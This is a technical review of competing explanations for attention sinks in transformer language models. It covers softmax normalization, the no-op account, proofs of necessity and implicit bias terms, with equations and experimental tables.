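# Competing explanations of attention sinks in transformer language models

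## What an attention sink is and what an explanation must account for

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Only its attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each head lets a token draw on earlier tokens in proportions that depend on the text. A large model has thousands of heads, and in many of them nearly every later token puts most of its attention on one particular token, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token, whatever word stands there. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt.

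Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in 2023. In 2019, Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov had already described the pattern as "null attention", and Kevin Clark and colleagues had seen something similar with separator tokens in BERT, an earlier model that reads text in both directions. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds the condition that the attention a sink receives must be out of proportion to the information the token carries. A noun that half the sentence refers back to may therefore draw a lot of attention without being a sink.

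### Causal softmax attention

Between layers the model keeps one vector per token. This running representation is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. From the vector of token *i*, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. The head's output for token *i* is then

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

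where *d* is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The query and key settle how much token *i* attends to token *j*, and the value is what token *j* contributes once token *i* attends to it. A further matrix maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, where the model adds it in.

Dividing by the sum, an operation called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. The sums stop at *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and its weight on itself is always 1. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in the first position. This token carries no text of its own and is identical in every input.

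### Counting sinks

Most studies since 2024 use a measure from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head *h* in layer *l*, they average the attention that the first token receives over all *T* tokens of a text, and they count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\bar\alpha^{(l,h)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{i1},\qquad \text{sink rate}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar\alpha^{(l,h)}>\varepsilon\right]$$

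Here *L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of heads in each layer. For a later position, the average includes only the tokens from that position onward. Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and *T* to 64, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. With these settings, they obtained the following sink rates for ordinary text, for tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and for one random token repeated 64 times.

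| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

A fixed threshold is easier to pass in a short text. If a head spreads its attention evenly, token *i* gives a weight of 1/*i* to each of the *i* tokens it can see, so the first token's average weight in a text of *T* tokens is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*T*)/*T*. This is about 0.07 for 64 tokens, 0.21 for 16, and above 0.3 for nine or fewer. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran into this effect in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* when they fed five models a single token repeated 16 times, an input that gives heads nothing to prefer. Between 75% and 96% of heads counted as having a sink at a threshold of 0.2, but fewer than 1% did at 0.3.

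The choice of ε matters as much on ordinary text. Barbero and colleagues counted 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B with ε set at 0.8, while Gu and colleagues counted 99% in the closely related Llama 3 8B with ε at 0.3. Sink rates are comparable only at the same length and threshold. A rate of 90% means that nine heads in ten exceed the threshold, not that 90% of the attention goes to the sink.

### The no-op account

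The familiar explanation starts from a second peculiarity of sink tokens: their value vectors are small. Gu and colleagues measured this in Llama 3 8B, and Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found it in Llama 3.1 8B and named it the "value-state drain". Write *s* for the sink weight, the attention that a given query places on the sink. The remaining tokens share a weight of 1 − *s*, so the size of the head's output obeys

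$$\|o_i\|\;\le\; s\,\|v_{\text{sink}}\|+(1-s)\max_{j\neq \text{sink}}\|v_j\|$$

If *s* is 0.95 and the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the longest of the others, the output is less than 15% as long as that longest vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This is called a no-op, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. On this view, a head attends to the sink when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function.

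One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B fits the description well. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) identified this "apostrophe head", and Barbero and colleagues later found that its value vector was shortest for BOS and longest for the apostrophe. They liken the head to an if-else statement whose default branch changes the token as little as possible.

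Guo and colleagues call an attention head active on a token if it contributes substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes little. They found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, counting from zero, is dormant on Wikipedia prose, where it attends to the sink, and active on computer code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions became clearly worse on code and hardly changed on prose, which supports what the attention maps suggest.

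Guo and colleagues found the same division of labour in a one-layer transformer with a single head, which they trained on strings of characters. After most characters, the next one was drawn with probabilities that depended only on the current one. After any of three "trigger" characters (*t*, *e* and the space), the string instead repeated the character just before the trigger. The trained head attended to that preceding character when the current character was a trigger, and to BOS otherwise. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact, because the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, had learned those.

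So some heads do use the sink as an off position. It is less certain how far this applies to the large majority of heads that pass the threshold. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate barely changes across the 17 text domains of the Pile, a large training corpus, so either fairly few heads switch on or off by domain, or about as many switch off as switch on. If heads use the sink when they have nothing to add, random tokens should, if anything, raise the sink rate, but they lowered it in all four models. That result is inconclusive, because random tokens lie far outside the training data and may activate heads through chance matches.

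### The facts to be explained

Sinks are a product of training. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000. No sinks formed when they trained for the same number of steps on sufficiently little data. Guo and colleagues followed OLMo-7B using public checkpoints from throughout its training. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly and then settled between 0.9 and 1. They tracked only one short prompt, so the exact figures are weak evidence. OLMo has no BOS token, but its first token still always becomes a sink.

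Attention sinks occur in models ranging from Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions changes the sink rate little. In Llama 2 7B, it rises from 92.5% to 92.9%. Gu and colleagues found that sinks formed under all six ways of encoding position they tried, including no position encoding. Sinks did not form when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid and dropped the normalization.

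The first token is the usual sink, but other tokens can be sinks too. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break also attracts heavy attention, and in some other models words such as "and" and "of" do too. Outside causal language models, Su and colleagues list BERT's separator tokens and patches of plain background in image models. BERT has no causal mask, so the mask cannot explain sinks in general, though it may well determine where they occur in models that have one.

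Sinks also tend to occur with massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate of a token's hidden state (its vector in the residual stream) whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 coordinates qualify, always in the same two feature dimensions. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and persist until layer 30. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

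Gu and colleagues give a mechanism for the link. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. If one or two coordinates are enormous, they stay large after rescaling while the rest become small, so the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the token was. The resulting key is short, but its angle to most queries is small enough to more than make up for that.

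According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers usually attribute sinks to massive activations. The two do come apart, however:

- When Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their small model with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimizer, the outsized hidden state of the first token disappeared and the sink stayed.
- In the repeated-token texts of Gu and colleagues, every token of the Llama and Mistral models has massive activations, and no sink forms because no token stands out.
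- Kiya and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 16, and in Mistral-7B it became a sink at an earlier layer than the one where its massive activations began.

Massive activations thus seem to be the usual way large models produce a sink. They are not sufficient for one, and evidence from the small model and Mistral suggests they are not strictly necessary either.

### Four questions

Much of the apparent disagreement over attention sinks arises because papers answer different questions. These include why a model needs a sink, why the sink is usually the first token, how the model forms it, and what effect it has. A good answer to one question may be irrelevant to the others.

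Explanations based on positional encoding or the causal mask mainly address why the first token becomes the sink. They start from what is distinctive about the first position, such as its position code or the fact that its token can attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues study this question and describe their account as complementary to explanations of what sinks are useful for.

The view of sinks as implicit bias terms mainly concerns how a model builds them. A bias term is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Ordinary attention has no such parameter, and on this view the model uses a token that is always available as a substitute. Work on massive activations also concerns how sinks are built, and it is still unsettled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports that an earlier explanation of how these activations arise holds for only a small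 number of models.

Two accounts describe the effects of sinks. The no-op account describes how attending to the sink affects one head's output. The over-mixing account of Barbero and colleagues describes the combined effect of many such heads, which slow the blending that would otherwise erase the differences between tokens over many layers or a long text. Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks must do something important, because they are widespread and nobody designed them in. But training can settle on a pattern because it is the easiest one to reach, and Gu and colleagues left open whether sinks improve a model's performance on downstream tasks.

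The two remaining explanations mainly address why a model needs a sink. One holds that softmax forces a sink to form, because the attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The other holds that the sink substitutes for a missing output gate, a learned multiplier that would let the model reduce a head's output directly. Su and colleagues treat the limits of softmax and the no-op account as a single theory. The two are compatible, since an idle head must put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a small value vector adds little to the output. But they are separate claims, because an idle head could also meet the constraint by spreading its weight over tokens whose value vectors cancel out. Anyone arguing that softmax is the cause therefore has to show why models settle on a sink instead.

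## Softmax normalization as the cause

According to the normalization account, sinks form because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so even an idle head adds some mixture of value vectors to the residual stream. Training can make that mixture harmless by giving one token, the sink, a high score for nearly every query and a value vector close to zero. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues offered this explanation in 2023, and Su and colleagues describe it as widely discussed.

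If softmax normalization causes attention sinks, concentrating attention on one token must work better than spreading it out, and sinks must disappear when researchers remove the requirement that attention weights sum to one.

### What a sink costs and what it saves

The logit of a key is its score for a given query before softmax exponentiates it. Suppose that *n* content keys all have a logit of 0 for some query, and that the sink has a logit of *z*. The sink weight *s*, and the logit needed to reach it, are then

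$$s=\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+n},\qquad z=\ln n+\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With three content keys at a logit of 0 and a sink logit of 5, the sink weight is 148/(148 + 3), or about 0.98. With 1,000 content keys, the same sink logit gives a weight of only 0.13, and reaching 0.98 requires a logit of about 10.8. Each tenfold increase in the number of keys adds 2.3 to the required logit, so 100,000 keys require about 15.4. A sink that works in long texts therefore needs a wide margin over the other tokens, though the margin grows slowly as the text gets longer.

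Without a sink, a head with equal logits outputs the average of the value vectors it can attend to. In a long text, this average may be small anyway. If the value vectors point in unrelated directions, the mean of 1,000 of them is about 3% as long as a typical one. But averaging does not remove what the vectors have in common.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove a lower bound on the sink weight that rests on this point. Suppose that the value vector of every content token extends at least $c_1$ along some shared direction, and that the sink's value vector is at most $c_0$ long. The head's output then extends at least $(1-s)c_1-s\,c_0$ along that direction, so an output no longer than δ requires

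$$s\;\ge\;\frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}$$

If $c_0$ is a tenth of $c_1$ and δ is a twentieth of $c_1$, the sink weight must be at least 0.86. The bound explains why an idle head would concentrate its weight instead of spreading it, but only if the head's value vectors share a direction. Otherwise, spreading is still possible.

### Adding 1 to the denominator

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed a small change that would let a head attend to nothing. Writing $z_{ij}$ for the logit of key *j* for query *i*, he added 1 to the denominator of softmax:

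$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{1+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(z_{im})}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator makes the attention weights sum to less than 1, and the output shrinks towards zero as all the logits fall. Ordinary softmax would give the same result if the head also attended to one extra token with a logit fixed at 0 and a value vector of zero. The change scales the weights of all the real tokens down by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

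If the sum-to-one constraint causes sinks, softmax-plus-one should remove them, but it seems to do so only in part. According to Gu et al.'s review of earlier tests, Xiao et al. and Kaul et al. (2024) both found that this change weakened the sink on the first token. However, Xiao et al. noted that a sink could still appear on other early tokens.

The fixed logit is a possible reason. With 1,000 content keys at a logit of 0, the added 1 takes up about a thousandth of the weight. To reduce the total weight on content to 0.02, the head would have to lower every one of those logits to about −10.8, the same margin as before with the sign reversed. If training can raise one token's logit more easily than lower a thousand others, a sink remains useful even with the extra term. Some later models learn the sink's logit instead of fixing it at 0, which is relevant to the account of sinks as implicit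 bias terms.

### Attention without normalization

Gu and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by retraining their Llama-style model of about 60 million parameters with other attention functions. A sigmoid turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other tokens. ELU plus one turns each logit into a positive weight with no upper limit. Other variants allow zero or negative weights. Gu and colleagues trained some versions with the weights divided by their sum and others without this step. The validation loss in the table measures prediction error on text held out from training, so lower is better.

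| Raw weight of a key | Divided by the sum? | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ordinary softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| ELU plus one, applied to query and key separately | Yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| Plain product of query and key | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |
| Product after a small network transforms each | Partly | 0.19% | 3.85 |
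| Product after a small network transforms each | No | 0.74% | 3.91 |

The two sigmoid models make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in normalization. Sinks appear in 30% of heads in the normalized model and in fewer than 1% in the unnormalized model, which also has a slightly lower loss. The unnormalized model's sink rate stayed between 0.18% and 0.81% across six combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Several other models failed to train, including ELU plus one with normalization, so the table is missing results that could have provided a second clean comparison.

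Without normalization, a head's weights are not shares of a total, so the usual sink rate is undefined. For these models, Gu and colleagues divided each weight by the sum afterwards and applied the threshold to the resulting shares. This makes it harder for a model to be classed as free of sinks, because a head that gave all tokens almost no weight, but the first token a little more than the rest, would still count as having one. Even by this measure, hardly any heads had sinks.

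One of the small-network variants divides by the absolute value of the sum or by 1, whichever is larger, and still forms almost no sinks. Its weights can be negative, so a head can make tokens cancel each other out directly. Sinks therefore depend on the full sum-to-one constraint, with weights that are both positive and fixed in total. Gu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that sinks stem "at least partially" from the way normalization ties each token's weight to the others.

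The result held when they trained models with 1 billion parameters. The softmax model had a sink rate of 45.11% and a loss of 3.07. The unnormalized sigmoid model had a sink rate of 2.46%, a loss of 3.10, and no massive activations. Both models behaved similarly when fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect in their small model: the sink disappeared when they replaced softmax with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

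These are still small models with moderate sinks, whereas public models such as Llama 3 8B have sinks in more than 90% of heads by the same measure. Besides removing the constraint, dropping the division makes the size of a head's output depend on how many tokens it can attend to, and the training signal for one token's weight no longer involves all the others. The sigmoid pair therefore shows that normalization makes the difference in these models, but not whether sinks form because idle heads must still assign their weight to some token or because normalized weights train differently.

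### A task that forces a sink

Training experiments show what softmax models learn, but not whether a solution without attention sinks was possible. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that no such solution exists for one simple task.

The task is an idealized version of heads such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. The input is a sequence of *L* vectors. The first is a BOS token, and one of the others, at a random position *j*, is the trigger. Three coordinates of each vector mark whether it is the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates, of which there are at least two, hold random content, except in the BOS token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far apart from BOS, and everywhere else it must output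 zero:

$$y_j=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k,\qquad y_i=0\ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

Ran-Milo measures a model by its worst error at any position of any possible sequence. The models in the proofs consist only of attention layers, with no feed-forward parts and no residual connections. For these models there are three theorems, in which ε and δ can be as small as one likes:

- **One softmax layer.** If the worst error is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the weight on BOS is at least 1 − ε at every position other than the trigger.
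- **Several softmax layers.** If the worst error is small enough and the trigger is not in position 2, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is at least one layer, and at least one position other than BOS and the trigger, where the weight on BOS is at least 1 − ε.
- **One ReLU layer.** There is a model with no error at all that never puts any weight on BOS.

The proof for one softmax layer is by contradiction. Let η be the worst error, *b* the BOS vector, and *V* the matrix that turns a token into its contribution to the output. The steps below apply to positions before the trigger.

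1. In position 1, BOS can attend only to itself, so the output there is *Vb*. The correct output is zero, so *Vb* is at most η long.
2. Suppose that the sink is missing. At some position before the trigger, the weight on BOS then stays below 1 − ε in a fixed share of sequences, however small η becomes. In a fixed share of sequences, some content token *x* must therefore receive at least a fixed weight γ.
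3. The same token *x* could also have stood in position 2, where only *x* and BOS are visible. The output there must be nearly zero, and BOS contributes almost nothing, so *x* must contribute almost nothing either. Adding more tokens can only reduce the weight that softmax gives to *x*. Its contribution therefore stays small in longer sequences too, at no more than 4η.
4. A contribution is a weight times *Vx*. Since the weight is at least γ, *Vx* can be at most 4η/γ long, so the matrix *V* almost erases *x*.
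5. This happens to a fixed share of randomly drawn tokens. Among them there must be two, *z* and *z′*, that differ in a single content coordinate by a fixed amount.
6. Now place each of them just before a trigger *t*. The correct outputs, (*z* + *t*)/2 and (*z′* + *t*)/2, differ by a fixed amount. But *V* has nearly erased both tokens, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of *Vt* and can differ only along that one direction. With at least two content coordinates, one can choose a pair whose difference points substantially elsewhere. For small enough η, the model must get at least one of the two wrong.

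Step 3 answers the objection that value vectors could cancel out. If a token's value vector cancelled only in combination with others, the token would produce an error whenever it appeared without them. The last step rules out the remaining alternative, giving all ordinary tokens small value vectors, because the head has to use their content when the trigger arrives.

Positions after the trigger need an extra argument. When the trigger is in position 2, the correct output there is the trigger token itself, so *V* cannot erase it, and later tokens must give it almost no attention weight. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence then reduces this case to the one above.

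Ran-Milo gives a solution for ReLU attention in which a key's score is 1 if the current token is the trigger and the key is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of tokens after BOS gives the average over those tokens at the trigger, and all weights are zero at other positions. ReLU attention needs no sink because it can give every token zero weight.

The same proof covers any attention function whose weights always add up to at least some positive constant, as long as adding a token never increases the weight on another token. Sigmoid attention with normalization meets both conditions, but softmax-plus-one fails the first because its weights can add up to nearly zero.

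Ran-Milo also trained models on the task, using sequences of 16 tokens. A one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger, with negligible variation over 1,000 test sequences. The ReLU version reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on BOS. The multi-layer models had residual connections, which the theory leaves out. All heads formed sinks in a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer. Most heads formed clear sinks in a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, but at least one put almost no weight on BOS at any later position. ReLU models of both sizes formed no sinks.

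### How far the theorems reach

The theorem's most important assumption is its task, in which the correct output is exactly zero at every position except one. The theorem also bounds the worst error. In a real transformer, a head's output is added to the outputs of many other heads in the residual stream, and later layers can tolerate or correct a small unwanted contribution. The apostrophe head comes close to the idealized task, but nobody knows how many other heads with sinks resemble it. Ran-Milo leaves open which other tasks force a sink.

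The multi-layer theorem is much weaker than the single-layer one. It guarantees only one sink at one position in one layer, which is much less than a pattern found in most heads. The proof uses only position 2, where the token can attend only to BOS and itself. If no layer has a sink there, each of the *D* layers passes on at least a share ε of the token, so the whole stack passes on at least εᴰ. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the error is small compared with εᴰ, which is 10⁻³² for ε = 0.1 and 32 layers. As it stands, the proof therefore gives no practical reason to expect sinks in a deep model, although the trained four-layer models did form them.

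Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to an assumption about token positions. Steps 3 and 6 move tokens to the start of the sequence, which works only if any pair of token vectors that can occur late in a text can also occur in positions 2 and 3. The synthetic task meets this condition by construction, but in a model that adds position codes to its tokens, the vector for a word in position 500 may never occur in position 2.

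The objection concerns Ran-Milo's proof more than the conclusion. Súkeník and colleagues account for position codes and say they can recover the main theorem, without the assumption, from a more general result. In that result, sinks and zero output are equivalent under certain geometric conditions. Like Ran-Milo's theorem, it applies to heads that must output zero, and it matters most for the tests of the over-mixing account.

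### A second softmax across depth

If normalization produces sinks, an architecture with more normalization might produce stronger ones. One way to test this is with attention residuals, which make the input to each layer a weighted average of the initial token vector and all earlier layers' outputs, instead of their plain sum. A second softmax sets the weights. Because these weights must also add up to 1, a layer with nothing to contribute has the same problem as an idle head.

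Luo and colleagues converted Llama 3.2 1B to this architecture by further training and compared its attention maps with those of the ordinary model in layers 0, 9 and 14. They report a substantially stronger sink on the BOS token and more extreme activations. Kurtosis, which measures how much rare large values dominate a distribution and equals 3 for a bell curve, averaged about 3 in the ordinary model. With attention residuals, it exceeded 100 in the first layer and stayed between 50 and 70 afterwards. The largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28.

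They then added an explicit option to select nothing, using softmax-plus-one across both tokens and layers, and a rule that gives less weight to layers whose heads are mostly idle. Across three models, this combination cut average kurtosis by 95.90% and the largest activation by 81.75% relative to plain attention residuals. These reductions are consistent with the normalization account, but the extra rule makes it hard to attribute them to softmax-plus-one alone. Both figures also measure extreme activations, which can occur without sinks.

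The theory does not show that a second softmax must strengthen sinks. One proposition states that a combined score for concentrated attention is at least as high with attention residuals as without them, but it assumes the same of each of the score's three parts, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Another result is that averaging across layers gives a sink weight between the lowest and highest of the individual layers, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge does not by itself create a sink. Attention residuals therefore add suggestive evidence from one kind of architecture, and the experiments with sigmoid attention remain the stronger test.

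### What normalization leaves open

Removing normalization has eliminated sinks in every model described here, but models that keep it are not guaranteed to form them. Gu and colleagues trained several softmax models whose sink rates differed widely. A model trained for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0004 had a sink rate of 18.18% and a loss of 3.73. With a quarter of that learning rate and four times as many steps, the sink rate fell to 6.29% while the loss improved to 3.67.

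Changing the fixed total has a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues made the weights add up to 2, the sink rate rose to 29.10%, and when they made them add up to 0.1, it fell to 3.59%. In both cases, the head still had to assign the full total. They show that this change is mathematically equivalent to rescaling the value or output matrix and adjusting the training settings to match. How often sinks form therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on the constraint.

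In some models, each token can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. Tokens far into the text cannot see the first token, yet their attention weights still add up to 1. Gu and colleagues found that the earliest token in the window typically does not become a new sink. Softmax models with output gates also lack sinks, which suggests that the sum-to-one constraint matters mainly when a head has no other way to reduce its output.

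Normalization also does not determine which token becomes the sink. Softmax treats all keys alike, so swapping the logits of two tokens swaps their weights. In Ran-Milo's task, BOS is the natural sink because it has its own marker and no content, and because the required output in position 1 forces its value vector to be small. In ordinary language models, training determines the sink. When Gu and colleagues kept the same token in the third position of every training sequence, about 70% of heads formed a sink there and none formed one on the first token.

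How models form sinks is also unsettled. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction among a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the positional encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Architectures that lack any one of these components still form sinks, so different models probably form them in different ways.

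## Sinks as implicit bias terms

According to the implicit-bias account, attention lacks a bias term, and models learn to make up for it by storing constants in a token that every later token can see. Two versions of the account differ on what the missing constant is. In the value-bias version, it is a vector that the head adds to its output. In the key-bias version, it is a fixed place for spare attention, and the sink adds nothing to the output.

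### When a sink is a true bias

Write $s_i$ for the sink weight at token *i*. Separating the sink from the other tokens in the head's output gives

$$o_i=s_i\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-s_i)\,\bar v_i,\qquad \bar v_i=\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-s_i}\,v_j$$

where $\bar v_i$, the content average, is the weighted average of all the other value vectors. The first term is a true bias only if both $s_i$ and $v_{\text{sink}}$ are constant. If $s_i$ varies, the first term varies with it, and the factor $1-s_i$ also rescales everything else in the output.

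Suppose that $v_{\text{sink}}$ is (1, 0) and that *s* is 0.8 at every token. A token with a content average of (0, 2) then gets an output of (0.8, 0.4), and a token with a content average of (3, −1) gets (1.4, −0.2). Both outputs equal (0.8, 0) plus a fifth of the content average, so a head with an explicit bias of (0.8, 0) and value vectors a fifth as long would produce the same outputs without a sink.

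Suppose two tokens have the same content average, (0, 2), but sink weights of 0.9 and 0.3. Their outputs are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.4). From the first token to the second, the sink's contribution falls to a third and the content's contribution grows sevenfold. Adding a constant vector to the content average cannot reproduce this change, because it would give both tokens the same output. If $v_{\text{sink}}$ is zero, the sink only rescales the content average by $1-s$, which is why *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats $1-s$ as an implicit gate.

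The sink's value vector is nearly constant. A BOS token at the start of the text can attend only to itself, so each head computes the same value vector for it in every text. Without BOS, the first token varies between texts, but massive activations remove most of the difference. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% of the entries developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the normalized vectors of such tokens point in nearly the same direction once the massive activations have appeared.

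The sink weight *s* is constant only in some heads. A head that is dormant on prose can keep *s* near 1 throughout an article, so it adds something close to a bias. The sink in Gemma's apostrophe head is not a true bias, because *s* is high at most tokens but low just after an apostrophe.

### The value-bias version

Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed the value-bias version in their 2024 study of massive activations. They split the attention output of Llama 2 7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. In the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the tokens with massive activations are "Summer" and the first full stop. Their joint contribution was nearly identical at every position, and it looked similar for other prompts. If the two tokens have nearly equal value vectors, their joint contribution depends little on how a later token divides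 its attention between them.

They also overwrote the massive activations at the layer where these first appear and measured the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Replacing the massive activations of Llama 2 7B with their averages over 100 texts left its perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite and cut the mean accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

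Image models gave a similar result. Some have "registers", extra learned tokens that designers add to the input. After every layer, Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced each register's vector with its average over 10,000 images. This changed accuracy on the ImageNet test by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models of different sizes.

These experiments show that the sink holds constants and that some models depend on them. The experiments do not show which constant matters, because a token with a fixed vector has both a fixed key and a fixed value, and zeroing the massive activations disrupts both.

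Mingjie Sun and colleagues then supplied the constants directly. They gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)\,v_j+\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d)\,v'}{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)+\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d)}$$

They call these parameters explicit attention biases. But the weight on $v'$ depends on the query $q_i$, so the result is an artificial sink outside the text, not a true bias in the sense above.

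They trained three versions of GPT-2: the default model, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with explicit biases $k'$ and $v'$. All three performed equally well at the end of training. The default model and the one with a sink token developed massive activations. The model with explicit biases did not, and its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

Su and colleagues conclude in their survey that the attention sink also disappeared. But the comparison measured massive activations, and when Gu and colleagues added the same parameters to their own small model, the sink moved from the first token to $k'$.

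GPT-2 is also an awkward model for this test, because the published version already adds a learned constant to every query. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, setting that constant to zero drastically weakens the sink. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, extended the tests of explicit biases and other remedies to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that whether explicit biases remove massive activations depends on the model.

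### The key-bias version

Gu and colleagues tested which constant matters by adding the key and the value separately to their small model, with the same training settings each time. The table gives the share of heads with a sink on the added parameter and on the first token.

| Addition to the model | Sink rate, added key | Sink rate, first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
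| Learned sink token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only, added after softmax | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The learned value without a key is the only true bias in the table, because the head adds it regardless of the attention weights. It leaves the sink on the first token almost unchanged. The key with a zero value takes over the sink completely, although it adds nothing to the output. If models formed sinks to obtain a constant vector, the learned value should reduce the sink on the first token, and the key with a zero value should leave it in place. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks act like key biases, which store extra attention without contributing to the output.

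The added key attracts about four times as many heads as the first token does in the unmodified model. In a small model with little training, turning a real token into a sink may be hard enough that many heads do without one. Consistent with this explanation, massive activations appeared with the learned sink token and the value-only bias, where the sink has to be a token in the sequence, but not with a separate key.

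Gu and colleagues next gave the learned key a fixed, nonzero value vector. With a length of 1 in a single coordinate, 70.03% of heads still had their sink on the added key. This share fell to 44.43% at a length of 5 and 1.51% at 20, where the sink rate on the first token rose to 25.88%. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72. Massive activations returned as the vector grew. A head that attends to such a key adds a large vector that the rest of the model has to cancel. Attending to a real token with a small value vector avoids this.

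When all heads shared the same key and value biases, the sink tended to return to the first token. This happened less when they shared only a key bias and the value bias was zero. That makes sense if the heads need different non-zero values but can all use zero.

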